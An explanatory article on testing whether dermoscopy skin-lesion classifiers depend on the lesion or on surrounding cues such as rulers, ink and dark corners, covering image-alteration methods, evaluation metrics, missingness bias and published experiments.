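# Do skin-lesion classifiers use the lesion? Testing dermoscopy models by changing the image outside it

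## What is in a dermoscopy image besides the lesion?

A dermoscopy classifier is a program that takes a magnified photograph of a skin lesion and returns a diagnosis, often as a probability that the lesion is melanoma, the deadliest form of skin cancer. The photograph also shows healthy skin, hair, optical effects of the lens and anything the doctor left in the frame, such as a ruler or a pen mark. In the image collections used for training, some of these appear more often with one diagnosis than another, so a program can score well by relying on them even if it judges lesions poorly. Researchers test for this by blurring, brightening, covering or replacing everything outside the lesion and checking whether the program's output changes.

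### Moles, melanoma and the dermoscope

Dermoscopy means examining or photographing skin through a lit magnifying lens, usually at about ten times magnification. Ordinary light reflects off the surface of the skin and hides what lies beneath. A dermoscope reduces that reflection, either with gel or alcohol between the lens and the skin or with polarised light, so that structures below the surface, such as the pigment network, become visible. This improves detection moderately. The review *Imaging in Cutaneous Melanoma* reports that examiners catch 82.6% of true cases with dermoscopy and 70.5% without it.

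A mole, or nevus, is a benign growth of melanocytes, the cells that make pigment. Melanoma is a malignant growth of the same cells, which is why the two can look alike. *The HAM10000 dataset* (Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler, 2018) describes moles as usually symmetric in colour and structure and melanomas as usually chaotic. Simple surgery can cure early melanoma.

Doctors screen lesions with the ABCDE rule: asymmetry, border (uneven or not), colour (one or several), diameter (6 mm is the usual yardstick) and evolution, meaning change over time. A single photograph can't show evolution. The other four features are in different parts of the picture, so painting the lesion's pixels black removes the colours but leaves a shape with a border, a diameter and a degree of symmetry. Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019) used this to remove the features step by step in *(De)Constructing Bias on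 Skin Lesion Datasets*.

### From pixels to a probability

Most classifiers in this literature are convolutional neural networks. Such a network slides small grids of weights across the image. At each position, it multiplies the pixel values under the grid by the weights and adds the products. The sum is high where the image matches a pattern such as an edge or a dark spot. Later layers do the same to the outputs of earlier ones, so their patterns span more of the image. The last layer combines these outputs into one score *s*, and the formula *p* = 1/(1 + e^−s) turns the score into a probability of melanoma.

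Training needs labelled images and a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. The usual loss is −log *p* for a melanoma and −log(1 − *p*) for a benign lesion. For a melanoma, the loss is about 0.1 when *p* = 0.9 and about 2.3 when *p* = 0.1. The training program changes the weights in small steps that lower the average loss.

Medical collections are small, so researchers seldom start from random weights. They take a network already trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million everyday photographs, and fine-tune it, which means they continue training it on images of skin lesions. Bissoto and colleagues fine-tuned a network called Inception-v4. They shrank each image to 299 by 299 pixels and went through the training set 60 times, with random flips, rotations, crops and hue shifts to add variety.

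The loss depends only on the label and the probability, not on where the lesion is in the image, so the model can learn any pattern that lowers the loss. The random variations don't help much either. Attia and Mukherjee (2026) point out in *CAMEO* that these variations transform the whole image, so a ruler turns along with the lesion beside it.

### Where the images come from

The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) runs the largest public archive of skin-lesion images and has held competitions on it since 2016. *IMA++* (Abhishek, Kawahara and Hamarneh, 2025) counts more than 120,000 public dermoscopy images in the archive. Tests that alter only the area around the lesion need a lesion mask, which marks the pixels that belong to the lesion, and many of the images have none. The table draws on ISIC's list of its challenge sets and the counts in *IMA++*.

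| Collection | Dermoscopy images | Lesion masks |
|---|---|---|
| ISIC 2016 | 900 training, 379 test | Yes |
| ISIC 2017 | 2,000 training, 150 validation, 600 test | Yes |
| ISIC 2018, lesion-outlining task | 2,594 training, 100 validation, 1,000 test | Yes |
| HAM10000 | 10,015 | Full set in 2020, two years after the images |
| ISIC 2019 | 25,331 training, 8,238 test | Not in the release |
| ISIC 2020 | 33,126 training | Not in the release |
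| PH2 (Portugal) | 200 | Yes |
| Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy | About 1,000 | No |

HAM10000 contains pictures taken over 20 years at the Medical University of Vienna and at Cliff Rosendahl's skin cancer practice in Queensland, Australia. The Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy is teaching material for doctors. It includes textbook cases and deliberately hard ones, and its mix of cases doesn't match that of any real clinic. It has no masks, so Bissoto and colleagues generated them with a segmentation network, a program that outlines the lesion. The 2024 challenge used crops from whole-body photographs instead of dermoscopy images.

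A lesion mask depends on the judgement of the person who draws or approves it. Abhishek and colleagues gathered masks that experts traced by hand, masks that software filled in under expert settings, and fully automatic masks that a person then accepted. For 2,394 images they had two or more masks, which they compared using the Dice score. This is twice the shared area divided by the sum of both areas, so 1 is perfect agreement. About two thirds of the images scored above 0.8, but about one in ten scored below 0.5, meaning the annotators disagreed badly over which pixels were lesion.

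### From the lesion to the corner

A photograph might show a brown lesion on a man's back, near the middle of the frame. The surroundings are everything outside the lesion's mask, and they are mostly skin.

Both areas may contain artifacts, which are neither lesion nor skin. Researchers usually annotate the seven kinds used in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (Bissoto, Valle and Avila, 2020). Dark *hairs* run across the lesion and the skin. *Gel bubbles* are small bright circles with sharp rims in the fluid under the lens, and the *gel border* is the bright ring at the fluid's edge. A *ruler* with millimetre ticks extends from one side of the image, near a stroke of purple *ink* from a surgical pen. A coloured sticker, or *patch*, lies on the skin. The picture fades to black in the *dark corners* because the lens is round and the photograph is rectangular.

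Few real images have all seven. In *DermArtifactDB*, Gómez-Martínez, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) labelled about 20,000 images from three collections and found that how often each feature appears depends on the collection. Dark corners appear in 92.0% of PH2 images, 32.7% of ISIC 2019 images and 1.7% of Atlas images. Gel bubbles appear in 76.2% of Atlas images and in little more than a third of the others. Rulers are common only in ISIC 2019, where they appear in 20.3% of images.

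These figures depend on what each group counts as an artifact. In *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026) found rulers in 3,445 of the 25,331 images in ISIC 2019 (13.6%). Gómez-Martínez and colleagues found them in about 3,860 of 19,000 images (about 20%), probably because they counted any image with at least one visible tick mark. The two groups' figures for dark corners are closer, at 36.3% and 32.7%.

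Hair, bubbles and ink can also lie on top of the lesion. A change made only to the surroundings leaves those parts in place.

### How the surroundings come to track the diagnosis

Rulers and ink marks can be associated with melanoma, most simply because doctors add them to lesions they already suspect. Doctors measure the lesions that worry them, as Attia and Mukherjee note, and those lesions are more often malignant. Clinicians also use ink to outline areas of interest. Ink helps a surgeon find the right lesion again on a patient who may have hundreds, and *Tips and tricks in the dermoscopy of pigmented lesions* illustrates marking suspected lesions before removal. A program that relies on rulers or ink is therefore partly copying the judgment of the doctor it is supposed to help.

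Dark corners may be linked to melanoma through lesion size. A photographer can usually remove them by zooming in or cropping, but Pewton, Cassidy and colleagues (2023) point out that a large lesion may then no longer fit in the frame. Melanomas tend to be larger than moles, so their images would keep the dark corners more often. In a collection with equal numbers of melanomas and other lesions, Pewton and colleagues found dark corners in 2,062 melanoma images and only 569 of the others, which fits this explanation. Differences in clinics' devices and cropping may also contribute.

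Differences between clinics affect every artifact on the list. Each clinic has its own lens, fluid, habits and mix of patients. If one clinic uses a lot of gel and contributes mostly images of moles, gel bubbles will be correlated with moles in the pooled data. Hair varies with body site, age and sex, and so do the diagnoses. Coloured patches are more common with benign lesions in the ISIC images, according to *S²COPE* (2026), a paper on finding such cues automatically. Plain skin can also differ between clinics. Tschandl and colleagues describe the Australian patients in HAM10000 as having severe chronic sun damage, often visible around the lesion, while the Austrian patients came to a referral centre for people at high risk of melanoma.

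HAM10000 shows how strong a clinic effect can be. Doctors in Vienna use the MoleMax imaging system to photograph the moles of high-risk patients repeatedly, and the dataset's MoleMax images mainly show moles that had not changed for at least a year and a half. Of the 3,954 MoleMax images, 24 (0.6%) show melanomas, compared with 680 of the 3,363 images (20%) from Vienna's main digital database, which were taken with a different camera. The rates differ because doctors used one device to monitor moles and the other for a group with many more cancers.

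In 2020, Bissoto and colleagues tested whether any single artifact reveals the diagnosis. They labelled the seven artifacts by hand in 2,594 ISIC images and 872 Atlas images, and found only modest correlations with malignancy. They offer two explanations, which can both be true. A network may add up many weak cues, or the important cues may be small differences in equipment and procedure that people cannot see and nobody has listed. They think the second is more probable. If they are right, removing rulers and ink from the images won't remove the most important cues.

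### Shortcuts, scores and external tests

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is unreliable in practice. The ruler is the standard example, because it stops being informative when a clinic measures every lesion or none.

Whether a shortcut shows up in a classifier's results depends on the test. Suppose a classifier gives four melanomas the scores 0.90, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.15, and five moles the scores 0.80, 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, and a clinic treats any score above 0.5 as a warning.

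- Sensitivity is the share of melanomas that get a warning: three of four, or 75%.
- Specificity is the share of benign lesions that get none: four of five, or 80%.
- AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a random melanoma scores higher than a random benign lesion. There are 4 × 5 = 20 pairs, and the melanoma scores higher in 14 of them, so the AUC is 0.70. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

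Sensitivity and specificity change when the clinic moves its threshold. AUC does not, which is one reason why researchers report it so often.

Now suppose that the three highest-scoring melanomas had a ruler beside them, that no mole did, and that the ruler alone added 0.35 to each of those three scores. A second clinic photographs identical lesions without rulers. Its melanomas score 0.55, 0.35, 0.25 and 0.15, and the moles score as before. Sensitivity falls to 25%, while specificity stays at 80%. The melanoma now ranks higher in 10 of 20 pairs, so the AUC is 0.50, no better than guessing. Testing the model on the second clinic's images is an external test, which uses images from a clinic, device or population absent from the training data. The first clinic could not have found the problem by testing on its own held-out images, however many it used, because the rulers would have been in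 those images too.

The same arithmetic applies to real data. From the counts in Tschandl and colleagues, a rule that ignores the picture and calls every MoleMax image in HAM10000 a mole and every other image a melanoma has a sensitivity of 97.8% for melanoma, a specificity of 55.5% for moles, and an AUC of 0.77. An AUC in the high 0.70s on this collection is therefore, by itself, weak evidence that a model can judge lesions. This doesn't prove that any network follows such a rule. Tschandl and colleagues cropped the MoleMax images to a standard size and corrected the colours of some pictures, which may have removed traces of the device.

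Some external test sets overlap with the training data. ISIC 2019 contains HAM10000, for example, so a model trained on ISIC 2019 has already been trained on the HAM10000 images. External tests can also miss a shortcut that works at both clinics. If the second clinic also puts rulers beside the lesions that worry its doctors, the AUC stays at 0.70 and the test doesn't reveal that the model relies on rulers.

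## How does changing only the surroundings show what a model uses?

An external test changes the patients, the camera and the clinic's practices at once, so a fall in AUC doesn't show which of them the model depended on. Changing only the lesion's surroundings is a more direct test, because any change in the prediction must then come from something outside the lesion. The hard part is telling whether the prediction changed because the model relied on a shortcut or because the alteration may have produced an image unlike any in the training data.

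### Building the altered image

The test needs a model already trained on ordinary photographs, and its weights stay fixed throughout. Each test image *x* needs a lesion mask *m*, a grid of the same size with 1 at every lesion pixel and 0 everywhere else.

The tester first widens the mask by a margin, for instance 10 pixels in every direction. This protects the lesion's edge, which doctors use. *Privileged Lesion-Context Relational Distillation for Mask-Free Skin Lesion Classification* (2026) lists the transition at the lesion's border, redness and nearby pigment among the features that can support a diagnosis. The altered image is then:

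*x*′ = *m*·*x* + (1 − *m*)·*c*(*x*)

Here *c* is the alteration, and the multiplication is pixel by pixel. The formula returns the original pixel where *m* is 1 and the altered pixel where *m* is 0.

A sudden switch from 1 to 0 leaves a visible edge, so the tester feathers the join by lowering *m* gradually, for example through 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Where *m* is 0.75, the new pixel is three quarters original and one quarter altered. The transition must stay within the margin, or it will change the lesion too.

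The mask must come from the original image, because software that outlines the altered image may include part of the alteration. *Look at What Matters* (2026) documents this in photographs of the retina. A software mask of the visible retina included 0.3% of a corner region before a white marker was added there and 69.6% afterward.

Finally, the tester repeats the alteration at several strengths. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds, Backgrounds*, added random noise to either the object or the background of everyday photographs, at seven strengths with ten random draws each. As the noise grew, transformers (networks that divide an image into patches and relate the patches to one another) became relatively more sensitive to the object, while convolutional networks changed little, so a test at only one strength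 could have ranked the same models differently.

### What each alteration removes

*Gaussian blur* replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. A neighbour at distance *d* gets a weight proportional to e^(−*d*²/2σ²), so a larger σ spreads the average over a wider area. *Brightness change* multiplies every pixel by a factor such as 0.7 or 1.3 and caps values at the maximum. *Covering* sets every pixel to one colour, usually black or the average colour of the dataset. *Background replacement* surrounds the lesion with other skin, taken from another photograph or generated by a program.

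| Alteration | Ruler ticks and thin hairs | Coloured patches | Skin tone | Dark corners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | Removed if σ is large enough | Remain as soft blobs | Kept | Kept, with softer edges |
| Brightness change | Kept | Kept, lighter or darker | Changed | Kept, since black times any factor is black |
| Covering | Removed | Removed | Removed | Removed, though a black cover may resemble very large ones |
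| Background replacement | Removed | Removed | Replaced | Removed, unless the new background has them |

The alterations remove different cues, so a tester can compare their effects to narrow down why predictions change. If blurring the surroundings changes the predictions but changing their brightness doesn't, fine detail such as ruler ticks is a more likely cause than skin tone. Even covering the surroundings leaves the lesion's outline and size visible.

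Some versions of the test are designed to disturb the model less. In 2020, Bissoto and colleagues covered the surroundings with the pixel-by-pixel average of all the training images, so each part of the frame kept its typical colour. Attia and Mukherjee paint synthetic skin in six tones, from very light to deep brown. They add faint noise, a slight blur and a gentle gradient in brightness, because a model trained on flat colour could learn to use it as a new shortcut.

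### Measuring the change

Researchers compare the model's outputs on the original and altered versions of the same images. Three measures are common:

- The AUC drop is the AUC on the original images minus the AUC on the altered ones.
- The flip rate is the share of images whose predicted label changes.
- The probability range is the highest minus the lowest probability that the model gives one lesion across all its versions, averaged over the lesions.

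Each of these measures misses something. If brighter surroundings raised every lesion's score by the same amount, the ranking and the AUC would stay the same, even if many moles crossed the threshold for a warning. The flip rate depends on that threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, a change from 0.49 to 0.51 counts as a flip, but a change from 0.10 to 0.45 doesn't. The probability range includes the larger change, but it compresses changes near 0 and 1.

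To avoid that compression, a tester can use the raw score *s*, from which the model computes the probability. *Inference Dynamics* (Wang and Lu, 2026) measures a cue's effect as the fall in the predicted label's raw score when the cue is removed. A 0.04 fall in probability corresponds to a fall of about 1.65 in the raw score when the probability starts at 0.99, but only about 0.16 when it starts at 0.55.

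Wang and Lu also discard image pairs in which the removal failed, changed other content or left conspicuous traces of editing. Tests on skin lesions could use the same checks, but they should not keep only the pairs where removing the cue had a large enough effect, as Wang and Lu do. That rule makes sense for tracing how a cue spreads through a network, but it would invalidate an estimate of how many images depend on the cue.

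### A worked example with 100 lesions

Suppose a model classifies 50 melanomas and 50 moles and gets 84 of the 100 right. When the tester blurs the surroundings of each lesion, ten right answers become wrong and four wrong answers become right, so accuracy falls to 84 − 10 + 4 = 78%. The 6-point drop in accuracy understates the effect of the blurring, which changed 14 predictions.

The exact McNemar test checks whether such a fall in accuracy could be luck. It uses only the 14 images whose results changed and calculates how often 14 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 10 to 4. This would happen 18% of the time, so 100 images are too few to establish that blurring the surroundings lowers this model's accuracy in general. With 1,000 images and the same proportions, the split would be 100 to 40, and the chance of one at least that uneven would be below one in 100,000.

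The 14 flips don't need a significance test. A fixed model normally returns the same output for the same image, so the change to the surroundings caused all of them. It is unclear whether the model relied on something the blur removed or reacted to the blur itself.

Next, the tester blurs the lesion and leaves the surroundings sharp, and accuracy falls to 66%. Moayeri and colleagues combine the two results in a score called relative foreground sensitivity (RFS):

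RFS = (*a*_bg − *a*_fg) / (2·min(*ā*, 1 − *ā*))

Here *a*_bg is the accuracy with the background corrupted, *a*_fg is the accuracy with the foreground (the lesion) corrupted, and *ā* is their mean. The denominator is the largest gap possible between two accuracies with that mean. In the example the mean is 0.72. The higher accuracy can be at most 1, which is 0.28 above the mean, so the largest gap is twice that, or 0.56. When the mean is below 0.5, the limit comes from the lower accuracy, which can't fall below 0. The score for the example is (0.78 − 0.66)/0.56, or about 0.21. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a positive score means corrupting the lesion reduced accuracy more than corrupting the background did.

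Because this test has only two classes, it is fairer to compare the score of 0.21 with 0.52 than with 1, the top of the scale. Moayeri and colleagues used ten classes, so a model that guessed would be right about 10% of the time. With equal numbers of melanomas and moles, guessing is right 50% of the time. A model that ignored the surroundings completely and guessed once the lesion was gone would have accuracies of 84% and 50%, which give a score of only 0.52.

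Moayeri and colleagues also define the score for single images, using the probability of the correct label instead of accuracy. This lets a tester find the lesions for which the surroundings matter more.

### Why the two areas should be equal

If the lesion fills a quarter of the frame, blurring the surroundings alters three times as many pixels as blurring the lesion. A model that relied equally on every pixel would therefore lose more accuracy when the surroundings were blurred, and its RFS would wrongly suggest a preference for the background.

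With random noise of equal strength per pixel, the total disturbance (the square root of the summed squares) grows with the square root of the area. Surroundings with three times the lesion's area would therefore receive √3, or about 1.7, times as much disturbance as the lesion. Moayeri and colleagues repeated their tests with the total held equal and found nearly the same trends, though the differences between kinds of object shrank slightly. This suggests that unequal areas matter little in everyday photographs, but a collection in which most lesions are small needs its own check.

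The simplest check is to blur a patch of the surroundings with the same area as the lesion, which in the example is a third of the surroundings. Suppose accuracy is then 82%. The mean of 82% and 66% is 74%, and the score rises from 0.21 to 0.16/0.52, or about 0.31. The tester should try several positions and report each separately, because a patch near the edge of the frame may cover a ruler, while a patch beside the lesion covers only skin.

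Altering equal areas of lesion and skin still doesn't guarantee an equal change. Blur barely alters smooth skin, but it can erase the pigment network inside a lesion. Reporting the average change in pixel value for both regions would show how unequal the two alterations were.

### When the alteration itself changes the answer

Ordinary clinical photographs rarely show a lesion on a black background, so a model trained on them may give an odd answer for such an image even if it never uses the surroundings. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, call this missingness bias.

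Jain and colleagues blacked out small squares in ImageNet photographs and tested ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, on them. When half of each image was black, the network mostly predicted a few unrelated labels, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. It seemed to be classifying the pattern of black squares. Its predictions changed quickly even when the researchers removed the least important squares first. Once a quarter of the image was black, the predictions had little connection with the picture.

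*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan that a model correctly labels as containing a tumour. Blacking out irrelevant parts of the scan changes the label to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. A careless reader could conclude that the model had relied on the blacked-out parts.

Covering part of an image can itself change a model's prediction. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) shows this with a photograph of a spider in its web. After an image generator painted the spider out, the network correctly labelled the remaining patches as "spider web". Placing a cover where the spider had been then switched the patches around it to "garden spider", though the picture no longer contained one. The paper does not settle why this happened.

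One way to look for this problem is to compare how often the model predicts each label before and after the alteration. Sridhar and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of *q*·ln(*q*/*p*) over the labels, where *p* is a label's share of the predictions on original images and *q* its share on altered ones. If a model calls 30% of the original lesions melanoma and 60% of the altered ones, the divergence is 0.6·ln(0.6/0.3) + 0.4·ln(0.4/0.7), or about 0.19. Identical shares give 0. A large value is a warning, but it doesn't show what caused the shift. If a model had learned to treat an object as a sign of a benign lesion, removing the object would also push its predictions towards melanoma.

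Researchers have proposed several remedies:

- The tester can fill the gap with realistic content, although the filling may add traces of its own.
- With a transformer, the tester can drop the unwanted patches and process only the rest. Jain and colleagues found that a transformer often kept its original prediction this way even when large parts of the image were missing.
- Convolutional networks need a complete rectangle of pixels. For these, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, propose layer masking, which carries the mask through the network's layers and greatly reduces the influence of the cover's colour and shape.
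- Sridhar and colleagues adjust the model's final scores so that its predictions on altered images match those on the originals. This suits tools that explain single predictions. In a test of the surroundings, it could also erase part of the effect that the tester wants to measure.

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) offer a better control for this purpose in *Noise or Signal*. They cut objects out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds to make two sets of images. One set used backgrounds from other images of the same class, such as a bird on another bird's background, and the other used backgrounds from images of a random class. Both sets have rough edges and other traces of pasting, so the difference in a model's accuracy between them isolates the effect of a misleading background.

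A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 96.2% on the original images, 82.3% with backgrounds from the same class and 76.3% with random ones. The same-class images serve as a control because they were cut and pasted in the same way as the random ones, so the 6.0-point difference between the two sets can be attributed to the background's content. Without that control, the whole 19.9-point drop from the original images would have been attributed to it. The other 13.9 points came from the cutting and pasting, or from losing details of the original background that others of its class don't share.

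A dermoscopy version of this test would put each melanoma on skin from another melanoma image and then on skin from a mole image. Removing the donor image's own lesion leaves a hole that the tester has to fill. Xiao and colleagues tiled a strip of the background across the frame. They avoided neural networks that generate missing content, because such a network might learn to fill a gap in a flower with an insect. In a melanoma image, it might add something that looks like a melanoma.

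### Edges, masks and spreading colour

A hard edge matters more in dermoscopy than in most photographs because the lesion's border is part of the diagnosis. If the tester cuts exactly along the mask and puts flat colour outside, a lesion that faded gently into the skin now ends abruptly. The margin and the feathered join prevent this, but the margin also keeps a ring of original skin, including some information about skin tone and any hair or ink close to the lesion. Running the test with several margin widths shows how much the result depends on the width.

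Errors in the mask can make a model seem to rely on the surroundings more or less than it does. If the mask misses part of the lesion, the tester alters that part by mistake, and the model appears to rely on the surroundings when it was using the lesion. If the mask is too large, it may cover a ruler, which then stays unchanged, and the test can miss the model's reliance on it. Attia and Mukherjee, for example, derived their masks from saliency maps, which score each region of an image by its apparent influence on a model's output. The area shared by these masks and dermatologists' outlines averaged only 42% of their combined area, and it was below 10% for 4.1% of images.

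Attia and Mukherjee computed the masks once and used the same altered images for every model. This makes comparisons between models fairer, and they describe the result as a relative measure. A single model's flip rate still can't be trusted on its own, because damage to the lesions may have caused some of the flips.

Blur has a further problem. If the tester blurs the whole image and then puts the sharp lesion back, the lesion's colour has already spread into the skin around it. Along a straight edge, a pixel just outside the lesion takes about half of its new colour from the lesion. At a distance of σ the share is 16%, and at 2σ it is 2%. A dark lesion gains a dark halo and looks larger, and size is one of the features that doctors check. The remedy is to leave the lesion out of the average:

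*c*(*x*) = *G*[(1 − *m*)·*x*] / *G*[1 − *m*]

*G* is the Gaussian blur. The numerator blurs the image with the pixels inside the lesion mask set to zero. The denominator corrects for those missing pixels, so skin near the lesion doesn't turn dark.

### Altering only the test images, or the training images too

The experiments so far alter only the test images, which shows how an existing model responds when a cue disappears. A researcher can also train a new model on altered images and test it on images altered the same way. This shows whether the altered images still contain enough information for a new model to learn the diagnosis.

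*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) argues for retraining the model on the altered images, a method it calls remove and retrain. Without retraining, a fall in accuracy may come from lost information or from the unfamiliar look of the altered images. The paper includes a test on a simple artificial dataset in which only 4 of 16 features carried information. When the experimenters removed the 12 useless features first, a retrained model lost no accuracy until all 12 were gone. The paper also warns that when accuracy does not fall, the removed feature may have been useless, or the same information may be available elsewhere. For example, blurring away a ruler's ticks may leave its pale strip visible.

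Retraining on the altered images makes them familiar to the model, but *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (2024) points out that the experiment then evaluates a different model from the one in question. The new model may also learn from the alteration, and *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes how retrained models can predict the label from the shape of the removed area. Blacking out a lesion carries the same risk because its outline remains.

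*Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (Asare, 2026) tests networks trained to sort brain scans into three kinds of tumour and a class without tumours. Removing everything outside the brain from the test images lowered the trained models' accuracy by only 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points. Though small, the loss was statistically significant in eight of the nine training runs. Removing the brain instead lowered accuracy to between 25.8% and 40.3%, where guessing would give 25%.

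Asare then trained simple classifiers on images of only the background, using features from networks that had not been trained on these scans. These classifiers scored 84.1% to 88.5%, so the background carried a lot of information about the label. The models trained on whole scans used little of it. The scores may be high partly because almost all the tumour-free scans came from a single source, and partly because 36% of the test images had a near-duplicate in the training data.

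If Asare had run only the background experiment, the trained models would have seemed seriously flawed. A model can also lose a lot of accuracy when the surroundings change even though a retrained model finds no useful information there. In that case, the loss is more likely to come from the images being unfamiliar.

### A worked design: chest X-rays and eye photographs

Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024), in *Mask of truth*, ran both designs side by side. They used 93,203 chest X-rays with software-drawn lung masks, and 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye with expert outlines of the optic disc, the structure that doctors examine for glaucoma. They made five versions of each collection:

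- the full images
- images with the lungs or disc removed along the outline
- images with the lungs or disc removed along a rectangle, which hides the shape
- images with only the lungs or disc, cut along the outline
- images with only a rectangle around the lungs or disc

Models were trained on each of the five image versions and tested on all five, giving 25 combinations. A train-and-test change uses the same version for training and testing, while a test-only change uses full images for training and altered ones for testing.

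The chest X-ray results suggest that the models used information outside the lungs. Models trained and tested on images without lungs detected pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) with an AUC of at least 0.85, compared with 0.72 for a baseline that used only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray. The models trained on full images also did better on images without lungs than on images with only lungs, for all five conditions.

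Good performance without the lungs is stronger evidence than poor performance on the lungs alone. The poor performance could come partly from the black cover, and Sourget and colleagues note that the cut may disturb what the network computes along the lungs' edges. But an unfamiliar image has no obvious way of helping a model tell sick patients from healthy ones. The outline of the missing lungs might help, which is why the version with a rectangle is useful.

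Sourget and colleagues took the models trained on full images and enlarged the removed area step by step to find roughly where the information was. For most conditions, the largest fall in AUC came only when the mask covered most of the image. For pneumonia, the AUC stayed above 0.5 until the whole image was covered. If the models had depended only on tissue next to the lungs, a small enlargement should have caused the largest fall. A dermoscopy test can do the same by keeping a wider and wider ring around the lesion and altering only what lies beyond it. If predictions recover with a narrow ring, the model relies on the lesion's border or nearby skin. If they recover only when the edge of the frame returns, the model is most likely using rulers or dark corners.

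A model can legitimately use some of the image outside the lungs, because the heart lies there and doctors look at it to diagnose an enlarged heart. Sourget and colleagues therefore asked a radiology resident to read 75 of the images. In images without lungs, the resident found only 2 of 35 cases of disease, and one of those was an enlarged heart. The sample was small and had only one reader, but the result suggests that the models used information that doctors don't normally read.

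The results for eye photographs looked much better at first. Models trained and tested without the disc had AUCs of 0.58 or 0.44, close to guessing, while models with only the disc reached 0.78. Sourget and colleagues then enlarged the masks for one diagnosis at a time. The disc-only models' AUC rose to 1.0 at the smallest enlargement, so they were responding strongly to the size of the visible area, though disc size alone isn't a sign of glaucoma. A test that changes only the surroundings would not detect a model that uses the wrong feature of the right part of the image.

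They also tested all the models on full images from other collections. Models trained without the lungs or disc scored between 0.49 and 0.63, which fits the idea that the cues they used didn't carry over to other hospitals. But models trained on only the lungs or disc, cut out along the outline, did almost as badly, at 0.53 to 0.60. Both groups had trained on partly blacked-out images, so the unfamiliarity of full images may explain some of the failure here too.

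## Can a model predict the diagnosis when the lesion is hidden?

In dermoscopy, the train-and-test design goes back to 2019, when Bissoto and colleagues hid the lesions in two image collections and trained new networks on what was left. The networks still distinguished melanomas from benign lesions much better than chance. Part of this success came from the pixels around the lesion, but much of it came from the size of the covers, because larger lesions had larger covers and melanomas tend to fill more of the frame.

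### Hiding the lesion in steps

Bissoto and colleagues used 2,594 ISIC images and 872 Atlas images of melanomas, moles and seborrheic keratoses (benign, often scaly growths). They made four versions of each image:

- The *whole image* is the ordinary photograph.
- In the *blacked-out* version, the lesion's pixels are black but its outline is still visible.
- In the *bounding-box* version, a black rectangle just large enough for the lesion hides the outline as well.
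- In the *large-box* version, the rectangle measures at least 250 by 250 pixels in an image of 299 by 299, which is about 70% of the area. This step was meant to remove the lesion's size, the last of the visible features that doctors check.

They trained an Inception-v4 network on each version and tested it on the same version. For the ISIC results, they split the images at random ten times, with 70% for training and 30% for testing, and used the same splits for every version. They also trained on all the ISIC images and tested on the Atlas, again ten times. The table gives the average AUCs.

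| Version | Trained and tested on ISIC | Trained on ISIC, tested on the Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| Blacked-out | 0.773 | 0.723 |
| Bounding box | 0.771 | 0.713 |
| Large box | 0.711 | 0.715 |

On ISIC, the whole-image network was 0.363 better than guessing, and the large-box network was 0.211 better. On the Atlas, the three covered versions scored about the same, with differences no larger than the variation between runs.

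As a check, the researchers trained and tested a network on completely black images. Its AUC was 0.50, which rules out a leak through something other than the pictures, such as the order of the files. It doesn't rule out a leak through the boxes covering the lesions, because the boxes differ in size and completely black images are all the same.

The Atlas also grades each lesion by how hard it is to diagnose. For the hardest lesions, covering the lesion made little difference to the AUC, so the network had probably learned little from those lesions even when they were uncovered. Bissoto and colleagues suspect that it relied on artifacts for these images. Lesion size could also explain this.

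In a second set of experiments, Bissoto and colleagues added information instead of removing it. ISIC supplies maps of five structures that dermatologists look for, such as the pigment network. Adding these maps to the whole images didn't raise the AUC. Networks trained on only the maps and the lesion's outline did worse than networks trained on the surroundings with the lesion hidden. The researchers take this as a sign that training on the collection doesn't give networks the knowledge doctors have. But the maps may be poor. They are less detailed than the Atlas's descriptions, and the structures are hard to locate. The best program in the 2018 ISIC challenge reached an overlap of only about 0.3 with the experts' maps, where 1 is perfect.

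### The comparison with dermatologists

Bissoto and colleagues claimed in their 2019 paper that a network that never received the lesion did better than dermatologists. In their workshop talk, they compared the network's 71% with 67% for 157 dermatologists.

The 67% comes from a survey reported in *Comparing artificial intelligence algorithms to 157 German dermatologists* (Brinker, Hekler and colleagues, 2019). The doctors looked at 100 dermoscopy images from ISIC (80 moles and 20 melanomas) and chose for each one whether to biopsy or treat the lesion or to reassure the patient. They picked out 74.1% of the melanomas and correctly reassured 60.0% of the patients with moles, which averages to 67%. The survey included many doctors (56%) who were still in specialist training.

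The network and the doctors judged different images. In the same survey, 145 doctors scored 77% on 100 ordinary close-up photographs of other lesions, and Brinker and colleagues conclude that performance depends largely on which moles and melanomas are in the test. The 2019 paper contains a much higher figure for human judgement. The Atlas records a score for each lesion on the seven-point checklist, in which doctors add up points for suspicious structures, and those scores have an AUC of 0.917. That figure probably overstates doctors' ability because the Atlas has many textbook cases, but it shows that a single number is a poor measure of what dermatologists can do.

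The two figures also measure different things. The network gave each lesion a probability, so its AUC reflects a full ranking. The doctors answered yes or no, so a lesion that alarmed them counts the same as one that slightly worried them. We can roughly correct for this by assuming that the doctors' suspicion followed two bell curves of equal width, one for moles and one for melanomas. A sensitivity of 74.1% and a specificity of 60.0% would then correspond to an AUC of about 0.74, which is higher than the network's 0.711. The real curves are unknown, so this doesn't prove that the doctors were better, but it does show that the network's 4-point lead depends on how the doctors are scored.

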